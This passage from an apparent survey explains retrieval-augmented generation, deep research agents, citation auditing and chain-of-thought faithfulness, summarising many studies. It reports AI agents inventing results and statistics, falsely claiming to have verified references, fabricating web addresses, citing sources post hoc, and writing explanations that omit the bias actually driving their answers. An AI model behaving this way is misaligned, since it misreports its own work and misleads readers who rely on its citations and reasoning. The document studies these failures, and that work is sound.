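A more basic objection is that most scientific inference isn't deductive. Scientists generalize from samples, and their conclusions are defeasible, meaning new information can make it reasonable to withdraw them. A doctor may conclude from a positive test that a patient is infected, then learn that the test kit had expired and change her mind. In a deduction, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows after someone adds another.

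One reply is to formalize the probabilities. Suppose 1% of people have the infection, and the test is positive for 90% of infected people and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 infected test positive, and so do 495 of the 9,900 uninfected, so someone who tests positive has about a 15% chance of being infected. If the expired kit gives false positives for 20% of uninfected people, the chance falls to about 4%. Lean can verify both calculations, and they don't conflict because they assume different false positive rates.

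This answers the objection about defeasible conclusions, provided that the model includes the possibility that matters. Lean can't detect that nobody asked about the expiry date, or determine whether the 5% figure applies to this patient. Citing a source for each such number makes the premise easier to check but doesn't make it true. Judgements about which studies to trust, or whether a result in mice will hold in people, have to come from outside the proof.

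In some subjects, arguments consist almost entirely of these judgements. Krippendorf and colleagues give history as an example, because its events have many causes that are hard to model. They think formalization there could do harm by making arguments seem more trustworthy than they are.

Approximate laws are easier to accommodate, because an author can state the size of the error and the range in which the law holds. For the nitrogen example, the hypotheses could require a pressure of at most 10 atmospheres and a gas law accurate to within 1%. If 10 litres at 1 atmosphere are compressed to 10 atmospheres, the theorem gives a volume between 0.98 and 1.02 litres. It gives no prediction at 1,000 atmospheres, and experiments still have to establish the 1% error bound.

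### Checking calculations and code

Much scientific work consists of computation, and formal methods can check some of it even when the wider argument is statistical. A proof can show that a program carries out the intended formula or that a numerical method converges to the right answer. The guarantee may be probabilistic. For example, researchers have used Isabelle, another proof assistant, to verify that Monte Carlo estimates, which average over random samples, converge under stated assumptions. The proof establishes a bound on the chance of a large error, but any single estimate may still be inexact.

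The proof also has to cover the program that people run. Lean's real numbers are exact, while most scientific software rounds. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test for equality with 0.3 fails. Krippendorf and colleagues note that a guarantee about an ideal algorithm applies to the software only if someone accounts for rounding errors.

Neural networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations raise a similar problem. A tool called ∂-CROWN can guarantee a limit on how far a network's output is from satisfying the equation at any point in a region. Deriving a limit on the error in the solution from this requires further assumptions about the equation and its starting or boundary conditions.

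Simpler checks, such as checking units, are also useful. *Lean4Physics* (2025), a framework for college-level physics problems, gives models a library with its own system of units. Unit checking can reject a formula that adds a length to a time, but it cannot detect the error in a formula that uses 2*mv*² for kinetic energy instead of ½*mv*², because both have the units of energy.

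## How answering from retrieved sources works and where it fails

Many premises of scientific arguments come from published papers. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model such documents to answer from, including ones newer than its training data.

### From documents to an answer

In *OpenScholar* (2024), Asai, He and colleagues describe a system of that name for questions about scientific literature. It produces a first draft in six steps:

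1. Software splits 45 million open-access papers into passages of 250 words and puts the paper's title in front of each one.
2. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers). Passages about similar things should get similar vectors.
3. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the software picks the 100 passages with the most similar vectors. It adds candidates from a keyword search and a web search.
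4. A second network, the re-ranker, reads the question together with each candidate and scores how relevant the candidate is.
5. The software puts the best five or ten passages into the prompt, next to the question.
6. The language model writes an answer with citations to those passages.

A common measure of similarity in step 3 is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector **q** and the passage's vector **d**:

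cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖).

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the vectors. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (2, 1), passage A is (4, 2) and passage B is (3, 6), then A scores 10/10 = 1 and B scores 12/15 = 0.8, so A ranks first. Some systems use only the top line, which favours long vectors. B would then rank first, with 12 to A's 10.

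The encoder has to summarize each passage without the question, so it can lose the detail that matters. The re-ranker processes the question and the passage together, but it is too slow to run on more than 200 million passages, so it processes only the candidates. When Asai and colleagues removed the re-ranker from the version of OpenScholar that uses GPT-4o, the correctness score on computer science questions fell from 57.7 to 52.4 out of 100.

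Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under its present name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Their model did not read the retrieved passages together. It worked out how probable an answer would be with each passage alone, then added up the results:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

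Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *z* a passage, and the sum runs over the top-ranked passages. Suppose three passages have weights *p*(*z* | *x*) of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 given those passages. Its total probability is 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.61. A second version summed over the passages separately for each token, so one answer could draw on several passages.

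Later systems put all the passages into the model's input together. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) traces this change to FiD, a 2021 system. The model can then compare passages directly, but the calculation no longer includes an explicit weight for each one.

### Deep research

Searching once is often not enough. To find out whether later trials contradicted the first trial of a drug, a system has to identify the first trial before it can look for the others. "Deep research" agents therefore search repeatedly. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which, at each step, the agent reasons, sends a new search query, or writes the final answer from everything it has collected.

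Wong, Ong and colleagues write in *Deep Research Agents* that a deep research agent typically runs for 5 to 30 minutes and produces a structured report with citations. They regard these agents as an incremental improvement on ordinary retrieval, with many of the same weaknesses. The longer process also creates more chances for error, since a mistake in an early search can misdirect later ones.

### How small error rates combine

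Suppose, for illustration, that the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, that 95% of those passages are correct, and that the model uses 92% of the correct ones properly. Then

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.92 ≈ 0.79,

so about 79% of the answers are correct and properly based on a source. A perfect search would raise this only to 87%, because the other two stages would still fail as often as before.

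### The search misses the right passage

Hu and colleagues tested six deep research agents on 1,200 questions about recent papers in computer science, natural science, healthcare and the humanities. Half the questions asked the agents to identify a paper from clues such as its number of authors, a detail in a figure and its relation to another paper. On these questions, GPT-5 identified the right paper 71.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.5%. Gemini did worse despite running more searches (14 per question, against about nine for GPT-5).

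Hu and colleagues then gave one agent, DR Tulu, a fixed collection of papers and varied the search tool. BM25, a decades-old keyword method that ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words, led to the right paper 81.2% of the time. Two modern encoders, which are designed to match meanings, did so 63.0% and 49.3% of the time. The agent wrote its queries as strings of keywords, which suited BM25 better than the encoders. On open-ended questions with many relevant papers, one of the encoders did slightly better than BM25.

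Finding most of the important papers for a literature review is harder than finding a single paper. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of language model research. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the papers that the human experts had cited. Newer agents in a repeat test reached at most 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, which made their lists less precise. Experts' choices partly reflect taste, and some of the other papers the agents listed may have been good. But an agent that misses three-quarters of the papers experts cited can easily miss a study that would change the review's conclusion.

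### The source is wrong, outdated or retracted

Search systems rank passages by relevance, so they can rank a false passage highly. The experts who evaluated OpenScholar noted that it sometimes cited outdated papers, or less relevant ones when more representative work existed. The version they tested searched a paper collection that ended in January 2023, although its web search could find newer work. Wong and colleagues add that deep research agents depend on open-access material and don't show how they rank sources. A report may therefore cite a weak open-access study instead of a strong one behind a paywall, without its reader knowing.

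Systems that answer from retrieved sources can miss that a paper has been retracted. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, but a 250-word passage from the middle of that paper reads the same now as it did before. If the software copied the paper before the retraction, its copy won't even have a warning in the title. The system therefore has to check each source against an up-to-date list of retractions.

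Citation counts are a poor substitute for such a check. OpenScholar ranks papers partly by citation count, which usually helps it find influential work. But Wakefield's paper has a very high count, partly because so many later papers criticize it.

### The sources conflict

Sound sources can also disagree. The research organization FutureHouse built PaperQA2, a system that can search for such disagreements. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) used it to extract the claims from 93 randomly chosen biology papers and check each claim against the rest of the literature. It flagged an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper, and human experts confirmed 70% of them, or about 1.6 per paper. In one case, a paper stated that a gene variant had a positive effect on brain structure in people with schizophrenia, while a later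 study linked the variant's effects on the brain to a higher risk of the disease.

An ordinary retrieval system can easily hide such a conflict. If all ten passages in the prompt come from one side, the model has no information about the other side except whatever it retained from training. OpenScholar uses at most three passages from any one paper, so a single study can't fill the prompt. This limit doesn't help if several papers repeat the same mistaken claim.

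### The passages do not contain the answer

A passage can be on the right topic and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved material sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from it. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes the material sufficient. Sufficient material can still be false, because the definition doesn't require the answer to be right.

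Joren and colleagues used this definition to separate search failures from reading failures. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the material for questions from three standard test sets as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels were 93% accurate on 115 examples that people had also labelled. In one of the test sets, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient material.

The ideal model would decline to answer when neither the passages nor its own knowledge settled the question. The models often gave a wrong answer instead, and retrieval made them less likely to decline:

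| Model | Declined without retrieval | Declined with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of this drop is desirable, because retrieval makes more questions answerable. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient, perhaps because text on the right topic made them more confident. Even with sufficient passages, they were usually more likely to answer wrongly than to decline. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may decline more appropriately.

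A rule against answering when the retrieved passages are insufficient would be too strict, because the models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In other cases the model had learned the answer in training, or the passages supplied one missing fact. In the earlier illustration, if the model correctly answered 40% of the questions where the search had failed, the share of correct answers would rise from 79% to about 83%, but the retrieved passages would not support the extra answers.

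Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline to answer when the combined score was low. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions it answered by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and the open model Gemma.

### Training overrides the passage

A model that receives the right passage may still answer from what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues found signs of this in their first system. When it wrote about Ernest Hemingway's novels, the model relied on the retrieved passages for the first word or so of each title, then completed the title without depending on any particular passage. Given only "The Sun", the same text generator without retrieval continued with "Also Rises". On one set of questions, the full system also answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the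 answer.

A model's knowledge from training is useful until it conflicts with the source. Researchers can create such a conflict by, for example, changing "Berlin is the capital of Germany" to "Bonn is the capital of Germany" in a passage and then asking the model for the capital. The model has followed the passage if it answers "Bonn" and relied on its training if it answers "Berlin". Joren and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues that replaced names in passages with wrong ones or had a model write false evidence.

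In that example, the model's training is right and the retrieved passage is wrong. The reverse happens when a new trial overturns a result that thousands of older texts repeat. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* warns that a model may then summarize what it learned in training instead of the literature it retrieved. A model should not always favor its training or always favor the source, because either can be wrong. A reader who opens the cited paper can at least see that the answer differs from it.

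### The report adds claims of its own

A long report needs sentences that connect, compare and generalize, and there may be no single source that supports them. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes how the AI team at Oppo, a phone manufacturer, analyzed about 1,000 deep research reports. The team set 100 complex tasks and sorted the errors it found into 14 types. Writing the report accounted for 39% of the errors, searching for 33% and reasoning for 28%.

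Almost 20% of the errors were invented content that looked plausible. One agent stated that an investment fund had earned 30.2% a year for 20 years, a figure that was not public. Another listed 24 references and claimed to have verified them all, though several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of the original research. When agents could not access a database they had planned to analyse, they tended to keep the plan and fill that part of the report with made-up results.

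These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how many reports or sentences were wrong. The highest-scoring system, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, got 51 out of 100 for report quality.

### OpenScholar and PaperQA2

Developers of systems for scientific literature have added steps to catch some of these failures. OpenScholar writes a first draft, then up to three comments on it, such as that it covers only one kind of experiment. It can search again for the missing material before revising the text. Finally, the model looks for uncited claims that need a citation and adds a suitable source from the retrieved passages. The added citations make claims easier to check, but a citation is unfaithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense if the model did not use the source when writing the sentence.

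PaperQA2 differs more from plain retrieval. It can change its search terms after seeing what a search returns, and it can follow citations from relevant papers to others. A language model then reads the 30 best-matching passages one at a time, summarizes what is useful for answering the question and scores each passage's relevance. The model that writes the answer receives the most relevant summaries instead of the raw passages. When Skarlinski and colleagues left out the summaries or replaced the flexible search with a fixed sequence of steps, accuracy fell significantly.

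PaperQA2 was tested on 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings that appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. People with a doctorate in biology or a related science, or working towards one, answered the same questions. They could use any online tool, had about a week, and earned $3–12 per question depending on their performance.

| | PaperQA2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
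| Correct, of all questions | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Correct, of questions answered | 85.2% | 73.8% |

PaperQA2 and the experts answered about the same number of questions correctly. When PaperQA2 did answer, it was more often right, because it chose "insufficient information" for 21.9% of the questions. The title's claim of "superhuman" performance is based partly on this difference.

Skarlinski and colleagues also used PaperQA2 to write encyclopedia articles on 240 human genes that already had Wikipedia articles. Experts graded 375 statements from the two sets without knowing which set each came from. The cited source failed to support 13.5% of PaperQA2's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. A system that retrieves from Wikipedia, as the first one did, therefore draws on some badly cited statements, though these may still be true.

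To test OpenScholar, Asai and colleagues had scientists write answers to 108 questions, spending almost an hour on each. Sixteen experts compared these with machine-written answers. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the scientists' answers in 70% of comparisons, a version with a much smaller model in 51%, and GPT-4o without retrieval in 32%. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, but length does not seem to explain the result. When OpenScholar's answers were shortened to roughly human length, the experts preferred them or called a tie for 75% of questions, compared with 77% at full length.

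This preference is weaker evidence of accuracy. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to check many sources. When they explained their choices, they mentioned coverage in 29% of cases and citations in only 9%. *Nature* published the work in February 2026. Nature Asia's press release, *Computer science* (2026), repeats the researchers' warning that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

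Newer systems search in more steps. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), Ai2 based ScholarQA on OpenScholar, which it had built with the University of Washington. ScholarQA grew into the report-writing feature of Asta, Ai2's research platform, and Ai2 is extending the approach with DR Tulu. *ScholarQuest* (2026) describes another agent, PaperScout, that decides when to search and when to expand from a paper it has found. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that these agents still need better search tools. Adding keywords and other descriptive information to each paper in the collection improved DR Tulu's results by 8% on questions with one right answer, but by only 2% on open-ended ones.

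### How much retrieval helps, and when it hurts

The clearest comparison runs the same model with and without retrieved passages. Asai and colleagues did this for three models, using plain retrieval without OpenScholar's feedback steps:

| Model | Biomedical yes/no questions | Scientific claims, true or false | Computer science literature questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 → 75.2 | 66.8 → 75.5 | 41.9 → 46.7 |
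| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.5 → 77.4 | 76.9 → 78.2 | 44.9 → 48.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 79.3 | 45.0 → 52.4 |

The first two columns of results give the percentage correct, and the last gives a score out of 100. The gains range from 1 to 14 points. On the true-or-false claims, retrieval added almost 9 points for the smallest model but less than 2 for the larger ones, which already did well without it. Citations and quoted excerpts count toward the computer science score, so some of that gain may come from better sourcing rather than more accurate content. OpenScholar, which adds re-ranking and feedback steps, raised GPT-4o's computer science score further, to 57.7.

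Models often cite papers that don't exist when they recall references from memory, and retrieval also removes the need to do this. This benefit is separate from accuracy, and a real paper may still not support the claim it is cited for.

In one of the tests, which asked detailed questions about machine learning papers, retrieval lowered GPT-4o's score from 21.2 to 18.3 but raised the scores of both Llama models. The score measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer, so the drop may reflect a change in phrasing.

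There is stronger evidence that too many passages can make answers worse. The smallest Llama model improved when Asai and colleagues raised the number of passages from five to ten, but adding more reduced both its correctness and the accuracy of its citations. After extra training on scientific material, a model of the same size could handle up to 20 passages. Adding a step, such as summarizing the passages, can also reduce accuracy if the model that performs it is too weak. In PaperQA2, summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo or a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model led to lower accuracy than the raw passages.

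## Whether the cited sources support the claims

A source can be real and on the right subject and still not contain the claim that cites it. Suppose a model writes that a vaccine prevented 90% of infections in people over 65, and links to a paper. A reader can ask five things about that citation:

1. Does the paper exist?
2. Does the link lead to it?
3. Is the paper about this vaccine?
4. Does it report 90% for people over 65, and not, say, for adults of all ages?
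5. Did the model take the figure from the paper, or from its training?

A citation can be sound in one respect and faulty in another. A real paper can have a dead link, and a model can use a paper and still misreport it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that a source may support a claim and still be unsuitable for the reader's purpose, perhaps because the study is old or covered a different group of patients.

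### Citation precision and recall

Researchers summarize the fourth question, whether sources support claims, with two ratios:

citation precision = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their cited sources fully support / all claims that need a citation

Introductions and transitions don't need a citation, so recall ignores them. Here is an invented answer of five claims about a new sleeping pill:

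| Claim | Cites | What the sources report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The trial had 240 participants. | A | A gives 240 |
| 2. They fell asleep 18 minutes sooner, against 17 minutes for the older pill. | A, B | A gives the 18 minutes, B the 17 |
| 3. The effect lasted six months. | C | C followed patients for six weeks |
| 4. The most common side effect was headache. | Nothing | A reports this |
| 5. The new pill is cheaper. | Nothing | No source gives prices |

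The cited sources fully support only claims 1 and 2, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. Claim 4 counts as a failure even though source A would have supported it.

Precision depends on whether partial support counts for claim 2, where each source supports half of the claim. If it does, three of the four citations pass and precision is 75%. If each source must support the whole claim alone, only the first citation passes and precision is 25%. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train deep research agents, uses a judge that accepts a source if it supports some key points of a statement. A stricter judge would score the same answers lower, so precision figures from different studies are hard to compare.

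The two ratios can also differ widely. A report with 100 claims and only one citation, which is correct, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%. Neither ratio measures truth, since claim 5 may be true and a source may be wrong.

### Invented and dead links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the largest audit of links, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They had software request every web address in ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. When an address failed, the software looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. A copy meant that the page had once existed. If there was no copy, they counted the address as hallucinated.

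By this test, 3–13% of the addresses from each system had probably never existed. In total, 5–18% didn't work. The counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269 addresses, but the paper's abstract gives 53,090. Rao and colleagues regard their rates as conservative, but the archive is incomplete, so some addresses they counted as invented may have belonged to real pages.

Deep research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for ordinary chat with search. But the study covered only two such agents, and their rates were very different. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research invented 13.3% of its addresses, and it supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' total because it gave 113 per question. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than most of the chat systems, and most of its dead links had once worked.

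By contrast, none of the dead links cited by four of OpenAI's chat models had an archived copy. This suggests that the models sometimes made up web addresses instead of copying them from their search results.

Rao and colleagues also tested three newer models on questions from 32 fields, and the models produced 168,021 web addresses. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. It varied most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

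In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Looking up the cases would have shown that they didn't exist, but it takes more work to catch a real source that doesn't support the claim it's cited for.

### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. Their software paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. A judge model then decided whether each page was on the topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are seven of the results:

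| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 commercial models, support ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who clicks a few links and finds relevant pages would therefore learn little about whether those pages support the claims.

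Two features of the method probably lower the support scores. The judge fails a citation when the page contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it, but also when the judge is uncertain. When a passage has one citation at the end, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may be for only some of them.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make. With a limit of two calls, 79% of GPT-5.4's citations supported the claims they were attached to. This fell to 46% with ten calls and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so the models were misreporting what the pages said.

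Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found a possible reason when they examined three open-source deep research systems, in which several models pass material to one another. The parts that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sentences or excerpts, compared with 62% for a part that summarized all the documents from a search together.

On a sample of 20 questions, the three systems had citation recall of 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%, and their failures had different causes. In the second system, MS-Agent, most failures were lost or incomplete citations. Its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the original pages, so a well-founded claim could still count as a failure. In the third, TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. It often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source.

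An earlier audit found a similar range for commercial products. For *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026) put 303 questions to public AI search engines and deep research agents in August 2025. They report a citation accuracy (their term for precision) of 40–80% for deep research. GPT-5 had both the lowest score in their tables, 31% with ordinary web search, and the highest, 79% in deep research mode. Deep research is therefore not always worse than ordinary search, although it did worse on average in the audit of links.

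Venkit and colleagues also report the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, which ranges from 12.5% to 97.5% among the deep research agents. These figures need caution because, for two systems, the share is exactly 100% minus the share of statements that were relevant, and the definitions don't explain why.

People also cite badly. About a quarter of the statements in the Wikipedia gene articles mentioned earlier were unsupported. Those articles still did better than most of the research agents in the table, but the questions and graders were different.

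*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports a manual check of lymphoma treatment guideline updates drafted by GPT and Gemini. GPT invented 12 studies and took the wrong data from real ones in 15 instances. It stated specific study results correctly in 16 of 26 cases, and Gemini did so in 20 of 23. Both models also overstated evidence, for example by calling a modest benefit "practice-changing", which a reader could miss by checking only the numbers.

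An answer with good citations can still mislead by leaving out one side of a debate. DeepTRACE includes 168 debate questions, often slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Venkit and colleagues called an answer one-sided unless it included at least one statement for the position and one against it. Six of the seven newer configurations they tested gave one-sided answers 55–95% of the time, while the seventh, You.com's ARI, never did. GPT-5's deep research mode gave opposite one-sided answers when questions about the same debate were worded in opposite ways. Precision and recall can both be high for a one-sided answer, because each of its claims may have a source that supports it.

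### How reliable the judges are

A human judge reads the source and decides whether it supports the claim. In large audits, a language model does this instead. It checks whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. For example, "The drug lowered blood pressure in 40 men" entails that the drug lowered blood pressure in some men, but not that it works in women.

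People don't always agree on whether a source supports a claim. Hirsch and colleagues had two graduate students each label the same 50 sentences, using labels such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations". The students' agreement was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic method matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences. In DeepTRACE, the correlation between the judge model and human labels was 0.62 on 100 checks.

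The judge's errors also distort the measured share of good citations. Suppose a judge passes 85% of the citations that deserve it and 15% of those that don't. If 80% of a system's citations are good, the judge will report 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%. If only 20% of another system's citations are good, it will report 29%. The judge understates the gap between the systems but still ranks them correctly, provided its error rates are the same for both. An audit with a judge like this is therefore better for comparing systems than for measuring a system's exact rate of support.

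Studies also treat inaccessible pages differently. Onweller and colleagues count a page as a failed link if it blocks their software. Rao and colleagues do not, because most such pages open normally in a browser. Venkit and colleagues leave out the roughly 15% of pages they couldn't read.

### Citations added after the fact

Some systems produce unfaithful citations by design, because they write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. A model that is given passages before it writes can also answer from its training and then cite a passage that matches its answer.

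Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a model whose developers trained it to give cited answers:

1. The model answered a question from five passages and cited them.
2. The researchers copied a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered passage.

The added words contain no new information, so a model that cites the passages it uses should not change its citation because of them. Yet Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when that passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was chosen at random.

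Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that such rates need a comparison with the rates when no words are added. This is clearest for passages that the model has already cited elsewhere. When Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it cited those passages somewhere in the answer 79–90% of the time with the added words and 100% of the time without them, so the high rate came from how the researchers had chosen the passages.

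Khan and Bhuyan therefore counted only citations for the same claim. For relevant but previously uncited passages, the added words moved the citation in 9–15% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on one based on other web pages. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the model and the counting method both differ, so it isn't clear which accounts for the gap.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the altered summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

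This shows that wording can determine which passage a model cites. It doesn't prove that the answer came from training, because the model may have read the Ledger passage and then cited the wrong one. Khan and Bhuyan suggest instead that the model was following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage did contain the words.

Training models by rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to make their citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more. But the agents had to use supplied passages, and they might behave differently when they run their own searches.

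If a reader opens the source and finds that it supports the claim, that support holds however the model arrived at the citation. How the model arrived at it matters more to a reader who doesn't open the source and takes the citation as a sign that the answer came from research. Suppose a system can find a page that agrees with 90% of its right claims and 60% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so seeing a citation should raise a reader's trust in a claim from 70% to only 78%.

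When the evidence is mixed, a system that starts with a conclusion and looks for support may pass over studies that disagree with it.

### Repairs that researchers have measured

Dead links are the easiest fault to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which tests a link and looks for an archived copy, and let them replace bad links before they finished. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By another count in the paper, though, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented.

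The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, though most of those sampled were accessible. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, benefited less because it kept suggesting links that the tool had already flagged. Link checking also doesn't test whether a page supports the claim. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, 100.0% of GPT-5.4's links worked, but fewer than half of the pages supported the claims.

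A system could also refuse to cite any page it hadn't opened. Software could enforce this rule by checking citations against the system's log of opened pages. Rao and colleagues suspect that something like this explains the low rate of invented links from OpenAI's agent, but they couldn't examine how the agent works. Hirsch and colleagues discard citations to unopened pages when they score a report. Neither group measured how the rule would affect a working system.

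There is better evidence for keeping the source's own words. Hirsch and colleagues changed AI-Q, the best of their three systems, so that the model writing the report received excerpts from the sources instead of another model's notes. In a separate test, they kept the notes and told the writer not to use information without a citation. They tried each change on 50 questions:

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
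|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither change noticeably affected the quality score of the reports. The gains in recall are uncertain, because each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points. The improvement in precision from using excerpts is clearer. But 4–6% of the excerpts that Hirsch and colleagues checked had lost context that they needed.

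The most thorough way to fix unsupported claims is to check each claim separately. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes this for medical answers, which often combine several facts in one sentence. A system splits the answer into single facts, compares each with the source documents and corrects those the documents don't support.

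How well this works depends on the judge. The illustrative judge from earlier passes 85% of supported claims and 15% of unsupported ones. If it checks 100 claims, 60 of them supported, and the system deletes every claim that fails, 57 remain, of which 51 are supported. The share of supported claims rises from 60% to 89%, but the answer loses nine supported claims and keeps six unsupported ones.

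## Whether the written reasoning is how the model reached its answer

A model can write an argument that played no part in its answer, just as it can cite a page it did not use. Readers cannot detect this from the argument alone, so researchers use experiments to test whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it is how the model reached its answer.

### Changing the question or changing the text

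One way to test whether a chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer is to add something to the question that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever option the model had picked.

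The other kind of test changes the chain of thought. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the text off after each sentence and had the model answer straight away. If the model gives the same answer after two sentences of a ten-sentence chain as after all ten, the last eight made no difference, and the model had probably reached its answer before writing them. If the answer keeps changing until the ninth sentence, the answer depends on the text.

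*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that justify a predetermined answer instead of reflecting how the model reached it. Lanham and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any reasoning that comes after the answer is settled, and they note that such reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a model might recognize that 91 is 7 × 13, settle on "not prime", and then write out that factorization as its reasoning. Cutting the written reasoning short would not change the answer, even though it accurately describes how the model reached it.

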